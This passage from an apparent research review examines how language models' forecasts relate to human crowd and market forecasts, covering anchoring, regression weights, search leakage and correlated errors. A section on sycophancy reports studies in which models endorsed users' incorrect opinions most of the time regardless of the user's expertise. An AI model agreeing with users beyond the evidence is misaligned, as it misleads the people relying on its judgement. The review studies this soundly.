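One plausible reason these studies' results differ is that the first told models to reason step by step about explicit probabilities, while the second asked for an immediate answer. This would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models anchor less.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma switched answers in response to opposing advice 85% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible. Schoenegger and colleagues left the models' blind forecasts in the conversation, while ForecastBench's prompts contain a price and no earlier forecast by the model. If forecasting works the same way, a before-and-after experiment in a single conversation will produce a lower w than a comparison of separate runs.

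### Is sycophancy the cause?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants. It is a plausible explanation for the movement because developers train chatbots partly to win people's approval, and agreeing can help do that. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models endorsed users' incorrect opinions 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). The rate differed by no more than 4.4 percentage points for any model between users who were beginners and those who were advanced students of the subject. This is hard to explain as sound updating, since an advanced user's opinion should usually count for more.

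A market price is not the user's opinion, however. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a user's opinion from that of someone else's by asking models for probabilities in three versions of the same prompt: one with no opinion, one that attributed a belief to a named third person, and one that attributed it to the user. The tasks included moral and cultural judgements and, closer to forecasting, predicting how an unfinished conversation would end.

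For GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion had an effect equivalent to a move from 50% to 60%, but the third person's opinion was enough for a move to 58%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 54% and 52%, and the third person's effect was not statistically significant. Most of the movement depended on the opinion being the user's own only in some of the smaller models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the user's opinion raised 50% to about 63%, while the third person's slightly lowered it.

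*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) goes further and argues that agreement with users is one case of a broader habit of adopting whatever claims appear in the prompt. Models often moved towards a claim whether or not the user believed it, even when they were no longer acting as the user's assistant. The anchoring results are consistent with this, because the slot machine moved the answers of the raw Qwen and Llama models, which had not been through instruction tuning. Instruction tuning raised Qwen's anchor index from 0.25 to 0.34 and barely changed Llama's. Training for approval may therefore strengthen the effect of a number in the prompt, but it cannot be the only cause.

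The evidence connecting sycophancy to crowd forecasts is therefore indirect. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that training models to cooperate with users could also teach them to defer to other people mentioned in a prompt, but they did not test this. A model might also treat the presence of a human forecast as a hint about what the user wants. Atwell and colleagues make a similar point: when a prompt gives a third person's opinion and doesn't mention that the user disagrees, it may imply that the user shares that opinion. Schoenegger and colleagues made the hint explicit by telling the models that crowds usually beat individuals.

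### What the forecasting data can exclude

Most of these experiments differ from forecasting in ways that could change the result. Their questions generally have answers that a model may already know, so following a wrong source means abandoning knowledge, whereas a model often has little knowledge to abandon on a question about next year's election. Yes-or-no answers also hide partial movement. A model that goes from 95% to 55% after hearing from an expert still answers yes, while one that goes from 52% to 48% counts as having switched. Finally, nine experts who all answer no are a much stronger signal than a crowd median of 30%.

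On real forecasting questions, the ordinary models on ForecastBench would have scored better on average by copying the market price, so their accuracy did not generally suffer from following it too closely. Anchoring as strong as that found with random numbers in the laboratory would leave much of the movement unexplained.

Some evidence suggests that models move only part of the way toward a human forecast even when they should probably copy it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares models' forecasts with the market prices in their prompts. The forecasts mostly tracked the prices but were more cautious, especially where the market was almost certain. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market than Llama 4 Scout did. A model would produce this pattern if it started from a cautious blind forecast and moved only part of the way to the price. For example, a model with a blind forecast of 70%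 and a w of 0.8 would answer 90% when the market price was 95%. The paper's comparison covers only outcomes that occurred, for which caution always looks like a mistake.

The way a prompt presents the market price also seems to matter. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets on whether executives will use particular words in calls with investors. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when prompted to treat the market probability as a baseline to evaluate, particularly when that probability was in the middle of the range. Purely automatic anchoring would be less likely to depend on such instructions, but the result is consistent with both deference and sound updating.

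The forecasting data cannot separate those two, because the human forecast was nearly always informative and honestly labelled. GPT-4.5's near-perfect copying fits both. To tell them apart, researchers could give a model the same questions with the real price, with a price taken from an unrelated question, and with the real price under a false label. They could also vary the past accuracy they report for each source. If a model followed a "market price" just as closely after learning that the market had a poor record, its movement on ordinary questions would be much weaker evidence of good judgement.

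## Does combining human and model forecasts beat the human forecast alone?

In published tests, averaging a human forecast with one from a model that hadn't seen it has usually beaten the human forecast alone, but only slightly. The gain depends on how well the model searches and how much the human forecasters already know. Results for models that saw the human forecast first are harder to interpret, because part of the model's apparent contribution came from that forecast.

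### Early hybrids

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports that SAGE, a system that combined human and machine forecasts, was more accurate than a baseline of people who had no machine forecasts. The comparison ran for eight months, with 1,085 people and 398 questions. SAGE's machine forecasts came from statistical models that extrapolated historical data. The system competed in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which was run by a US intelligence research agency.

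SAGE used the machine forecasts twice. People could look at them while making their own forecasts, and the system then included them in the aggregate. Both steps seemed to help, but when someone moved towards the machine forecast, it influenced the aggregate both directly and through that person's forecast. This is the double counting described earlier, with the roles of human and machine reversed.

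Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, tested a similar combination with language models. Their system wrote search queries, collected and summarised news articles, generated several forecasts and averaged them after dropping the extremes. The prompt contained the question, its background and the news, but no crowd forecast, so the system's forecasts were blind. The test covered 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, with up to five forecasts per question at different dates. The combined forecast gave the crowd four times as much weight as the system.

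| Forecasts included | Share of all forecasts | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Mix's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 51% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 |
| First three dates | 84% | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 |
| At least five relevant articles | 84% | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| All three conditions | 22% | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 |

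The mix had the best Brier score in every row, even though the system alone was much worse than the crowd overall. The formula used earlier for exposed forecasts explains why. A mix's score is the weighted average of the two scores, minus a bonus for disagreement. With a fifth of the weight on the system, the weighted average is 0.155. The mix scored 0.146, so the bonus was 0.009. With these weights, the bonus is 0.16 times the mean squared distance between the forecasts, so that distance was about 0.056, or a typical gap of 24 percentage points.

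The formula also implies that adding a weaker model with a small weight improves the human forecast if the mean squared distance between the two forecasts is larger than the gap in their scores. Here the distance was 0.056 and the gap was 0.030, so the system met this condition. The best weight on the model is ½ − gap / (2 × distance), or about 0.23, close to the 0.2 it received.

Most of the gain seems to have come from questions on which the crowd was unsure. Forecasts on these questions made up about half the total and improved by 0.007, enough to account for the overall gain of 0.003. On the other half, where the crowd leaned strongly one way, the system apparently added almost nothing.

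The overall gain is about one standard error on either score. The comparison is more precise than that suggests because the forecasts are for the same questions, but Halawi and colleagues point out that their standard errors are probably too small, since they calculated them as if repeated forecasts were independent. The result is encouraging, but on its own it is weak evidence that combining forecasts helps.

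### Search, the price, or both?

Alur and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites and ran their system on 76 ForecastBench market questions, with and without search, and with and without the market price in the prompt.

| What the system had | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither search nor price | 0.116 |
| Price only | 0.103 |
| Search only | 0.085 |
| Search and price | 0.075 |
| The price itself, with no model | 0.096 |

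Without search, the model's forecasts scored 0.103, worse than the 0.096 that the price it was shown would have scored (lower is better). With search, the forecasts it made without seeing the price were better than the price, and adding the price improved them further. The system with both search and the price scored 0.021 better than the price alone, which put it about level with the superforecasters' score of 0.074.

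The advantage over the price may partly reflect timing, because the system could search for news up to the date forecasts were due. If the 0.096 was calculated from the older freeze value, some of the improvement came from news that traders had not yet seen when the organisers recorded that value.

Seventy-six questions are also too few to measure a gap of this size well. In the same data, superforecasters beat the price by about as much as the system did, and their lead over the price had a p-value of 0.07.

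### What the regression weights mean

To find out whether the system's and the market's forecasts contained different information, Alur and colleagues used a regression to find the mix of the two with the best Brier score, using nonnegative weights that added up to 1. They ran it on the 76 ForecastBench questions and on a harder set of 1,610 questions from actively traded markets.

| | ForecastBench market questions | Liquid markets |
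|---|---|---|
| System's Brier score | 0.075 | 0.126 |
| Price's Brier score | 0.097 | 0.111 |
| Weight on the system (95% interval) | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| Weight on the price | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Mix's Brier score | 0.079 | 0.106 |

Alur and colleagues' regression seems to have measured how much more weight the ForecastBench price should get in forecasts that had already used it. The system's score in the regression, 0.075, is that of the version with the price in its prompt, compared with 0.085 for the version without it. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to their system's forecasts, since it received a weight of only 0.14 and the mix of the two scored slightly worse than the system alone. (The mix was scored on questions left out when fitting the weights, so it can score worse than either input.)

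Suppose the best mix is 60% blind forecast and 40% price, and the model moves 40% of the way to the price when it sees it. Its exposed forecast is then already the best mix, so a regression on the exposed forecast and the price would give the price a weight of zero, even though the price makes up 40% of the mix. If the model moved further than 40%, the best weight on the price would be negative, which this method does not allow, so the regression would again give zero. In general, if the model moves a fraction w of the way to the price, a weight of a on the exposed forecast gives the blind forecast a weight of only a(1 − w), so the price's true share is 1 − a(1 − w).

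The published figures allow a rough estimate of w, the share of the way the system moved toward the price. In the ForecastBench regression, a weight of 0.87 on the system implies that its exposed forecasts were typically about 17 points from the price. If w was the same on every question, only a value of about 0.3 fits both this distance and the scores of 0.085, 0.075 and 0.097. The price's true share of the combined forecast would then be about 0.4, three times the weight the regression gave it.

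A w of 0.3 is far below the 0.66 to 0.89 estimated earlier for ordinary models on ForecastBench. Those models had no search and usually little recent news, so they had good reason to rely on the price. A system that does its own research had less reason to, and seems to have relied on it less. Sound updating would produce this pattern, but anchoring would also weaken as the model's own evidence improved.

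The same estimate suggests that showing the system the price gained nothing over simply averaging its blind forecasts with the price. That average would have scored about 0.075, the same as the exposed forecasts. These calculations ignore the system's final statistical correction and rely on an uncertain regression on 76 questions, so they are better evidence about how exposure distorts the weights than about the exact value of w.

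### Did the liquid-market forecasts see the price?

The result on liquid markets matters more for anyone hoping to improve a good human forecast, because the market price beat the system there, yet combining the two still beat the price alone. Alur and colleagues do not state whether the system's prompt included the price on these questions. If it did, the weight of a third would be hard to interpret.

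The system's liquid-market forecasts were probably made without seeing the market price, or nearly so, because they were about as far from the price as forecasts that were definitely made without it. The system's score and the market's differ by 0.015, and the best mix gives the system a weight of one third. Both can be true only if the mean squared distance between the system's forecasts and the price is about 0.045, or a typical distance of 21 points. The mix's score of 0.106 implies nearly the same distance. In a separate test on 1,750 open markets, where the system definitely did not see the price, its forecasts were typically 23 points away from it.

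By contrast, a model that leaned heavily on the price might make blind forecasts 23 points from the price, then move two-thirds of the way toward it once shown it. Its exposed forecasts would be only about 8 points from the price, with a mean squared distance of about 0.006. If those forecasts still scored 0.015 worse than the price, the best weight on them would be zero.

The weight of a third is therefore probably a fair measure of what the system's own judgement was worth. Vaticinus Research, by contrast, found that models without search add almost nothing to ForecastBench prices. Search is the most likely reason for the difference.

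### How reliable is the gain?

The mix improved on the liquid-market price by about 0.005, or 4%. The 1,610 questions came from 322 markets, each used at five dates, and forecasts on the same market share an outcome. If the researchers resampled the questions as though they were independent, the correct interval for the system's weight is wider than 0.12 to 0.47. Many of the markets also concerned related political and economic events, so there were fewer independent outcomes than markets.

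Leakage is a larger worry because these were past events, and a search engine could return a page updated after the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results contained leaked information. When they replaced the system's forecast with 50% on ForecastBench questions with several suspicious results, its score worsened by less than 1%.

They did not report that check for the liquid markets, where leakage had distorted a test of another model. That model, an open one from OpenAI, scored 0.108 on the same 1,610 questions, which would have beaten the market outright. But 17% of its news queries had returned information about the outcome, and those queries affected 57% of the questions. The main system used OpenAI's o3 and had much less leakage, but a few leaked outcomes could still account for much of a gain of 0.005.

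Live questions avoid this problem because nobody yet knows the outcome. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on open markets without showing it the price. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than answering 50% every time. The live result is consistent with the larger test, but 64 markets are too few to show that the system forecasts better than the price, and the researchers did not report a score for combining the two.

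### An agent with the price in its prompt

In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested a new system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), on the same 200 ForecastBench market questions used earlier to compare Cassi, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B. BLF works in up to ten steps. At each step, it runs a search or uses another tool, and updates a summary containing a probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. It runs this process five times for each forecast and combines the results.

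BLF had the price in its prompt and scored 83.8 on the Brier Index (higher is better), compared with 81.5 for the price alone. That was the highest score of any system compared, but no system was significantly better than the price.

Converted back to Brier scores, the results are 0.026 for BLF and 0.034 for the price. Over 200 questions, the difference totals about 1.6, less than the penalty for two wrong forecasts that were each almost certain. A couple of surprising outcomes could therefore have produced the whole advantage or hidden a larger one.

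Murphy also ran BLF without the price. The scores below are from before the final calibration step. They come from a separate breakdown, in which BLF with the price did slightly better than in the main comparison.

| Forecaster | Brier Index without the price | Brier Index with the price |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no search or tools | 67.8 | About 78.5 |
| BLF | 77.1 | 84.8 |
| Price alone | | 81.5 |

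This matches the pattern Alur and colleagues found. A model without search improved a lot when it saw the price but would have done better by copying it, while a model with search could beat the price. For the model without search, the calculation used earlier for ForecastBench's ordinary models gives a w of about 0.6, assuming the model moved the same fraction of the way toward the price on every question.

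One difference is that BLF's blind forecasts were clearly worse than the price. By the test given above, a fixed average of the two could still beat the price, but probably not by much. In the data from Alur and colleagues, the correlation between the system's errors and the market's was roughly 0.7 to 0.8. If the correlation for BLF were 0.7, the best fixed average of its blind forecasts and the price would have scored about 82. A fixed average could have matched BLF's actual score with the price only if the correlation were below 0.3, which is implausibly low for two forecasters predicting the same yes-or-no outcomes.

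BLF may therefore have used the price better than any fixed average could. A system that sees a price of 90% when its own research suggests 40% can look for what the traders know, and it can give the price more weight on some questions than on others. But the evidence for any advantage over averaging comes from the same 200 questions, and luck could explain much of it.

The price can enter BLF's forecast by a second route. When its five runs disagree, one version of the system pulls their average towards the price, using

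final log odds = α × average log odds of the runs + (1 − α) × log odds of the price

where log odds are the logarithm of the odds, and α falls as disagreement grows. If the runs average 60%, the price is 30% and α is 0.8, the final forecast is 54%. The runs had already seen the price, so this gives it extra weight. An analyst who then averaged BLF with the market would be adding the price for the third time.

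Unlike adding the price, adding other models did not help. When Murphy averaged BLF's blind forecasts with those of versions built on two other language models, the result on ForecastBench got worse with each addition. The other versions were less accurate, and all three made similar forecasts because they had the same instructions, tools and search results, so the other versions added much less separate information than human traders did.

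### Trading against the crowd

A model whose forecasts contain information missing from the market price should be able to make money by trading, so trading records offer another test. The results are mostly poor. Murphy cites *Prediction Arena* (2026), in which six leading models traded with real money on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Most lost money, with losses of 16% to 31% on Kalshi. In *PolyBench* (2026), which covered about 38,000 Polymarket questions, two of seven models made a profit. Turtel and colleagues trained a smaller model on past Polymarket questions, and it did better, with returns above 10%, but only in simulated trading.

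Despite these losses, the models may still have had something to add to the price, because trading costs or betting too much can turn a small advantage into a loss. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents, a model's blind forecast is 60%, and the model deserves a third of the weight. The best combined forecast is then 40%, so buying the contract is the right decision. A trader who believed 40% and wanted the fastest long-run growth would stake 14% of her money on each such bet, and her total would grow by an average of about 2% per bet over the long run.

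A model that trusted its own 60% forecast would stake 43% of its money. It would double its money if the event happened and keep 57% of it if not. If the true chance is 40%, betting this way shrinks its money by about 6% per bet in the long run. The model has useful information and bets in the right direction, but it loses because it gives the price no weight. A trading record therefore tests both the model's judgement and how well it combines that judgement with the market's.

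### When does a model add information?

For language models, recent news matters most. Every test above in which a language model improved on the crowd involved search, and in both tests where language models saw a price but could not search, they did worse than the price. The quality of the search matters too. On the full set of 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.123 without search and 0.122 with the weaker of two search services and a fixed set of queries. It scored 0.114 when it used the better service and could choose each query after reading the previous results. Poor search may partly explain an earlier finding that search does not help forecasters.

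In the tests by Halawi and colleagues, the system did better than usual when it found at least five relevant articles, but so did the crowd, and the gain from combining the two forecasts was slightly smaller than usual. Wide news coverage may make an event easier to forecast without giving the system any information the crowd lacks.

A model should also add more where the human forecast is weak, such as when a market has few traders or its price is out of date. The regressions fit this idea. After allowing for exposure, the best weight on the system's own judgement was about 0.6 on ForecastBench's market questions and a third on liquid markets. But the two sets also differed in subject, period and probably the age of the price, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trading volume.

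It is also unclear whether models can tell which prices to trust. Murphy let BLF look up as much as 60 days of past prices on two of the platforms, hoping it would use them to judge how reliable the market was, but this was no more useful than web search. The tool did not report trading volume, and BLF treated a price set by a handful of people much like one set by thousands. Murphy suggests using the number of trades and the amount of money available to learn how much weight to give each price. An analyst could already do something similar with blind forecasts by giving the model more weight in thin markets.

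AI forecasters can add the most on questions that have no human forecast. On ForecastBench's dataset questions, which have no market price, BLF scored 62.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 58.3 for a baseline that always gave the usual rate for that type of question. This difference was highly significant, unlike BLF's advantage over market prices. Testing BLF on all 400 questions, with five runs for each, cost about $250, or roughly 60 cents per question, and few human crowds would study hundreds of minor questions for that amount.

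A system can score better on such questions without using a language model's judgement. For questions about French temperatures, BLF skipped its language model and counted how often, over about 14 years, the temperature at that time of year had been above the threshold. BLF did no better than chance at predicting whether share prices would rise.

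## What links human and model forecasts when none is put in the prompt?

Even when the prompt leaves out the human forecast, a model may find it while searching the web or remember it from its training data. If it does neither, the model and the crowd may still rely on the same news and make the same mistakes. Models can also influence human forecasts, when people ask a language model about a question before forecasting it themselves.

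### Prices in search results and training data

Many questions used to test AI forecasters come from prediction platforms, where the human forecasts are public. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that models may be "piggybacking" on those forecasts. One of their examples comes from Manifold, a play-money betting site, where from May 2023 traders bet on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasons. Comparing a model with this market is circular if the model can read the market's price. Comparisons between two models can also mislead, since one may have seen more human forecasts than the other.

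If the model sees a human forecast without the researcher's knowledge, any measurement of w will also be wrong. In the earlier example, a model moved from 60% to 42% after seeing a human forecast of 30%. Suppose it instead finds the 30% in a news article during a run the researcher believes is blind, and answers 42%. When the researcher then puts the 30% in the prompt, the model gets no new information and stays at 42%. The measured w is 0, although the model had already moved 60% of the way to the human forecast. An analyst who averages this "blind" forecast with the human one will unknowingly count the human forecast twice.

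Blocking prediction-market sites, as Alur and colleagues did, does not remove news articles that quote the market price. Paleka and colleagues show that search engines' date limits can also fail in tests on past events, partly because websites update pages without changing the publication date. One page that a search engine dated to January 2024 highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. A market's own page could likewise show a price from long after the forecast date, when traders already knew how the event was turning out.

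Prices in a model's training data will be older. They could still matter for questions that stay open for years, but the data can't include a price for a question written after training ended. Developers' stated training cutoffs are only approximate, however. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a mid-November meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They add that it may have guessed, because in October the press was already discussing a visit.

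Paleka and colleagues show that models could copy human forecasts in these ways, but say they have no proof that such flaws inflated published scores. The best available check on the training route is Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which asked 15 models, without web search, for the probabilities of 208 statements taken from Manifold questions. Douven also looked up each market's price at each model's training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, had a Brier score of 0.273 (lower is better), compared with 0.132 for the market prices at its cutoff. Reproducing those prices would have halved its score, so it evidently had not memorized most of them.

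The model did not reliably remember outcomes either. It gave a probability on the correct side of 50% for 70% of the statements that had resolved before its training cutoff, compared with 44% of later ones. The difference suggests that it had learned some outcomes in training, but a model that had learned them all would have been right nearly every time. The web probably contains more about an event's outcome than about its price on a play-money market, so models seem unlikely to learn many human forecasts of minor events from training data. They may learn more forecasts of presidential elections and other events whose odds newspapers quote every day.

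Search is harder to rule out as a link, because the market price it returns is current and the model doesn't have to remember it. Paleka and colleagues suggest accepting that models can find the price and measuring how far they improve on the crowd. Researchers could then give models the price openly, since human forecasters can see it too. That would show whether a model adds information beyond the price, but an analyst who wanted to decide how much weight to give the model and the crowd would still lack a forecast made without seeing the price.

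### The same errors without contact

News that both the crowd and the model read is a different kind of link. Errors in that news can appear in both forecasts, like the errors in the misleading polls from the earlier election example. This link is still worth keeping, because a model that avoided everything the crowd had read would forecast badly.

Models from different companies also share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each prompt contained a question and its background but no news, and asked for a probability without reasoning. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each forecast to get its error, then correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude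 and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

Some of the models had probably learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly and with near certainty. This filter can't distinguish remembered outcomes from easy questions, but excluding those questions barely changed the average correlation, which rose to 0.78.

All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this bias, because it measures only how each model's errors vary around that model's average error.

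Spiro concludes that the three models are "a single oracle with noise", worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. But 1.3 is the upper limit for any number of models with this correlation, and the formula for the effective number of forecasters gives 1.18 for three. Spiro suggests several possible causes of the correlation, including overlapping training text and similar training to please users, but the data cannot separate them. Another likely cause is that all three models lacked information about the same recent events.

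### How much of the 0.77 is the outcome?

Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. This comparison is unreliable because the human figures come from an earlier study that used different questions. Spiro also measured errors against the outcome, and errors measured this way correlate even when forecasters have separate information, as in the coin game.

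Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%. Two forecasters each report 50% plus a random error of their own, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and these random errors are unrelated. If the event happens, both forecasts will be about 50 points too low, and if it doesn't, both will be about 50 points too high. The outcome adds a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to both forecasters' errors, while the random error adds only 0.15² = 0.0225 to each. The correlation is the shared part divided by the total:

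0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0225) = 0.92

Two forecasters who share no mistakes can therefore have a higher error correlation than Spiro's models. The measure also makes better forecasters look less independent. In this example, the correlation would rise from 0.74 to 0.99 if the standard deviation of the random errors fell from 0.30 to 0.05.

Most Metaculus questions are less uncertain than a coin toss, so the outcome contributes less than this to Spiro's figure. The Metaculus community prediction, which scored 0.084 on the same questions, allows a rough estimate of how much. Suppose it was well calibrated and the models knew nothing it had missed. Then 0.084 of each model's score, which ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, comes from uncertainty about the outcomes that all the forecasters shared. If the models' differences from the community prediction were unrelated, their errors would still have a correlation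 of about 0.52. For that correlation to reach 0.77, those differences must also have a correlation of about 0.5.

The models therefore seem to share mistakes that the crowd avoided, but much of the 0.77 comes from the outcomes. They also disagreed with each other more than the phrase "single oracle" implies. Spiro's figures mean that two models' forecasts were typically 25 to 30 points apart. They also mean that a simple average of all three would have scored about 0.150, better than the best single model's 0.161 but still far behind the crowd.

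A fair comparison would need forecasts from individual Metaculus users on the same questions. Researchers could then compare how strongly errors correlate between pairs of people and between pairs of models, ideally of similar accuracy, since accuracy raises the correlation. The models would also need the news available when those people made their forecasts. The correlation between the crowd's errors and a model's is more useful for someone who wants to combine human and model forecasts. Spiro had the forecasts needed to calculate it but does not report it.

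### Pooling many models

A group of models can look much more useful than it is when tested on questions whose outcomes were in the training data. Ten of Douven's 15 models were large ones that run on their developers' servers, and five were small enough to run on a personal computer. On the original 208 statements, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% worse than the large models' average. On 94 statements that resolved after every model's training cutoff, the gap was only 8.9%. An analyst who used old questions to decide how much weight to give a model alongside a human crowd could easily give it too much.

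Douven then tested several ways to combine the forecasts of all 15 models on the 94 later statements. Two of the methods, a small neural network and a logistic regression that gives each model a fixed weight, were trained on 160 earlier statements.

| Method | Brier score on the 94 later statements |
|---|---|
| Median of the models | 0.343 |
| Simple average of the models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
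| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Both learned methods beat every individual model. Douven argues that they did so by using differences between the models' errors, because the regression tended to give larger weights (positive or negative) to the models whose errors were least like the others', not to the most accurate models. The size of a model's weight had a correlation of 0.48 with the independence of its errors, but with only 15 models, a correlation of that size could fairly easily arise by chance.

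Most of the improvement may have come simply from more cautious forecasts. The simple average scored worse than answering 50% every time, so any method that gave more cautious forecasts would have improved on it. The regression beat the simple average by 0.072, and always answering 50% would have beaten it by 0.063. Douven also searched for a simple formula that imitated the neural network, and found one that uses only the difference between the forecasts of Gemini Pro and Claude Haiku. This formula always gives probabilities between 27% and 73%, and it scored 0.243.

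Caution is only part of the explanation. Given one true statement and one false one, the regression gave the true one the higher probability 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple average. Its weights apparently captured a little information that the simple average lost, although these models could not search for news.

The bots in Metaculus's FutureEval contests can search, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from them. In summer 2026, the team of the top ten bots nearly matched the professionals, scoring −0.26 against them (p = 0.935), but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The scores are logarithmic, so −12.08 means that the large team typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means that the top ten gave it about 0.3% less. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points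 either way, so the top ten could have been slightly better or slightly worse than the professionals.

The large team's result implies that the extra bots were weaker, because correlated errors alone would only have limited the benefit of adding equally good bots. In the previous contest, analysed in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams, which added bots in order of rank, did worse until the scores levelled off at around 50 bots.

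Weakness alone is not enough to make a large team of bots do worse than its top ten, either. Suppose the errors of ten good bots, measured from the ideal forecast, have a standard deviation of 0.10, and those of 264 weaker bots have one of 0.20. If every pair of bots has an error correlation of 0.7, the average of the ten good bots has an error variance of 0.0073, and the average of all 274 has a variance of 0.027, nearly four times as high. If the weaker bots' errors were instead uncorrelated with every other bot's, they would almost entirely cancel, and the variance for all 274 would fall to about 0.00015, far below that of the top ten.

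The most likely explanation is therefore that the extra bots were both weaker and wrong in similar ways. A shared bias, such as the tendency to overestimate "yes" that Spiro found, would have the same effect. Metaculus could learn more by scoring random teams of ten bots. If these teams did about as badly as all 274 bots together, that would show that the bots' separate errors cancelled little.

The contest also offers a hint that the best bots' errors partly cancel when their forecasts are pooled. In the summer's individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, yet the bot and professional teams finished level. The bots may have gained more from pooling because, at least in the spring contest, the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts. But equal accuracy doesn't show whether the bots and the professionals were wrong about the same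 questions.

### People who ask a model first

Models may already influence human forecasts. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last community prediction before November with the first one after the start of February 2023. Community predictions tended to move toward the three models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007).

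The community could have moved towards the models without being influenced by them. People learn more as events unfold, and the models, which produced their forecasts in 2025, may have had information about how some of the events turned out, which would bring both sets of forecasts closer to the truth. Once Spiro controlled for movement towards the actual outcome, the community had moved only 2.3% of the distance towards the models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.36).

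That coefficient is similar to a w for the whole crowd, with the models as the source of advice. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the result is evidence against heavy reliance on models but not against light reliance. The test had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.023. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give adequate power, but the reported standard error implies that reaching the usual 80% would take about 1,300.

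Timing is a more serious limitation, because the February predictions came only two months after ChatGPT's launch and nobody could yet have consulted the later models used in the comparison. Spiro also points out that Metaculus users are unusually skilled, and that a median would barely move if only a minority copied a model. The result is therefore little evidence of how much people rely on models now, particularly on sites with less experienced forecasters.

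Spiro also compared people's and models' biases across five subjects. Before ChatGPT's launch, the community overestimated "yes" most in much the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro takes the early match as a sign that models learned their biases from people, but five subjects are too few to support this, and the change between the two periods was not significant (p = 0.92). In the later period, the health figures are based on only six questions and the technology figures on eight.

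The early match could also have arisen because people's and models' forecasts were compared with the same outcomes. There were only 16 technology questions before the launch. If an unusual number of them happened to resolve "no", both the community and the models would seem too ready to expect technological change.

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of consulting a model more directly. In *AI-augmented predictions*, they asked 991 people to forecast six questions with access to an AI assistant. One group's assistant was designed to give advice in the style of a superforecaster, and another's was designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

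People with either of the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. The researchers also checked whether the assistants made people's forecasts more alike, which could have made the group's average forecast less accurate, and found no consistent sign that they did. The control group also had a model, so the experiment doesn't show how people with the stronger assistants would have compared with people working alone.

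Surprisingly, the deliberately poor assistant helped almost as much as the good one. There were only six questions, so however many people answered them, an assistant that happened to lean the right way on one or two could look much better than it was. Without one question that had an especially large effect on the results, the improvement was 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the poor one.

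The experiment does not show what would happen if a much larger crowd used the same model. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 0.20 for each person and 0.15 for the model, and everyone moves 30% of the way towards the same model forecast. The table shows how this changes the error variance for one person's forecast and for the average forecast of 100 people.

| How the errors are related | One person | Average of 100 people |
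|---|---|---|
| People's errors are unrelated to each other's and to the model's | 46% lower | 5.6 times as high |
| People's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other's but are unrelated to the model's | 46% lower | 27% lower |
| The same, but the part people share has a correlation of 0.7 with the model's error | 36% lower | 21% higher |

Consulting the model makes each person more accurate in every row, as it did in the experiment. The crowd's average can still become less accurate, because averaging 100 people removes most of their separate errors but none of the model's. In the first row, the crowd was so accurate on its own that the model could only add error. Real crowds are more like those in the other two rows, where the result depends on whether the model makes the mistakes that people already share.

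In all three rows, the variation between people's forecasts falls by about half. Schoenegger and colleagues may not have seen a consistent fall because people could ignore the assistant, or because it gave different people different answers. A crowd that pasted the same question into the same model and adopted its answer would be less protected from a fall in variation.

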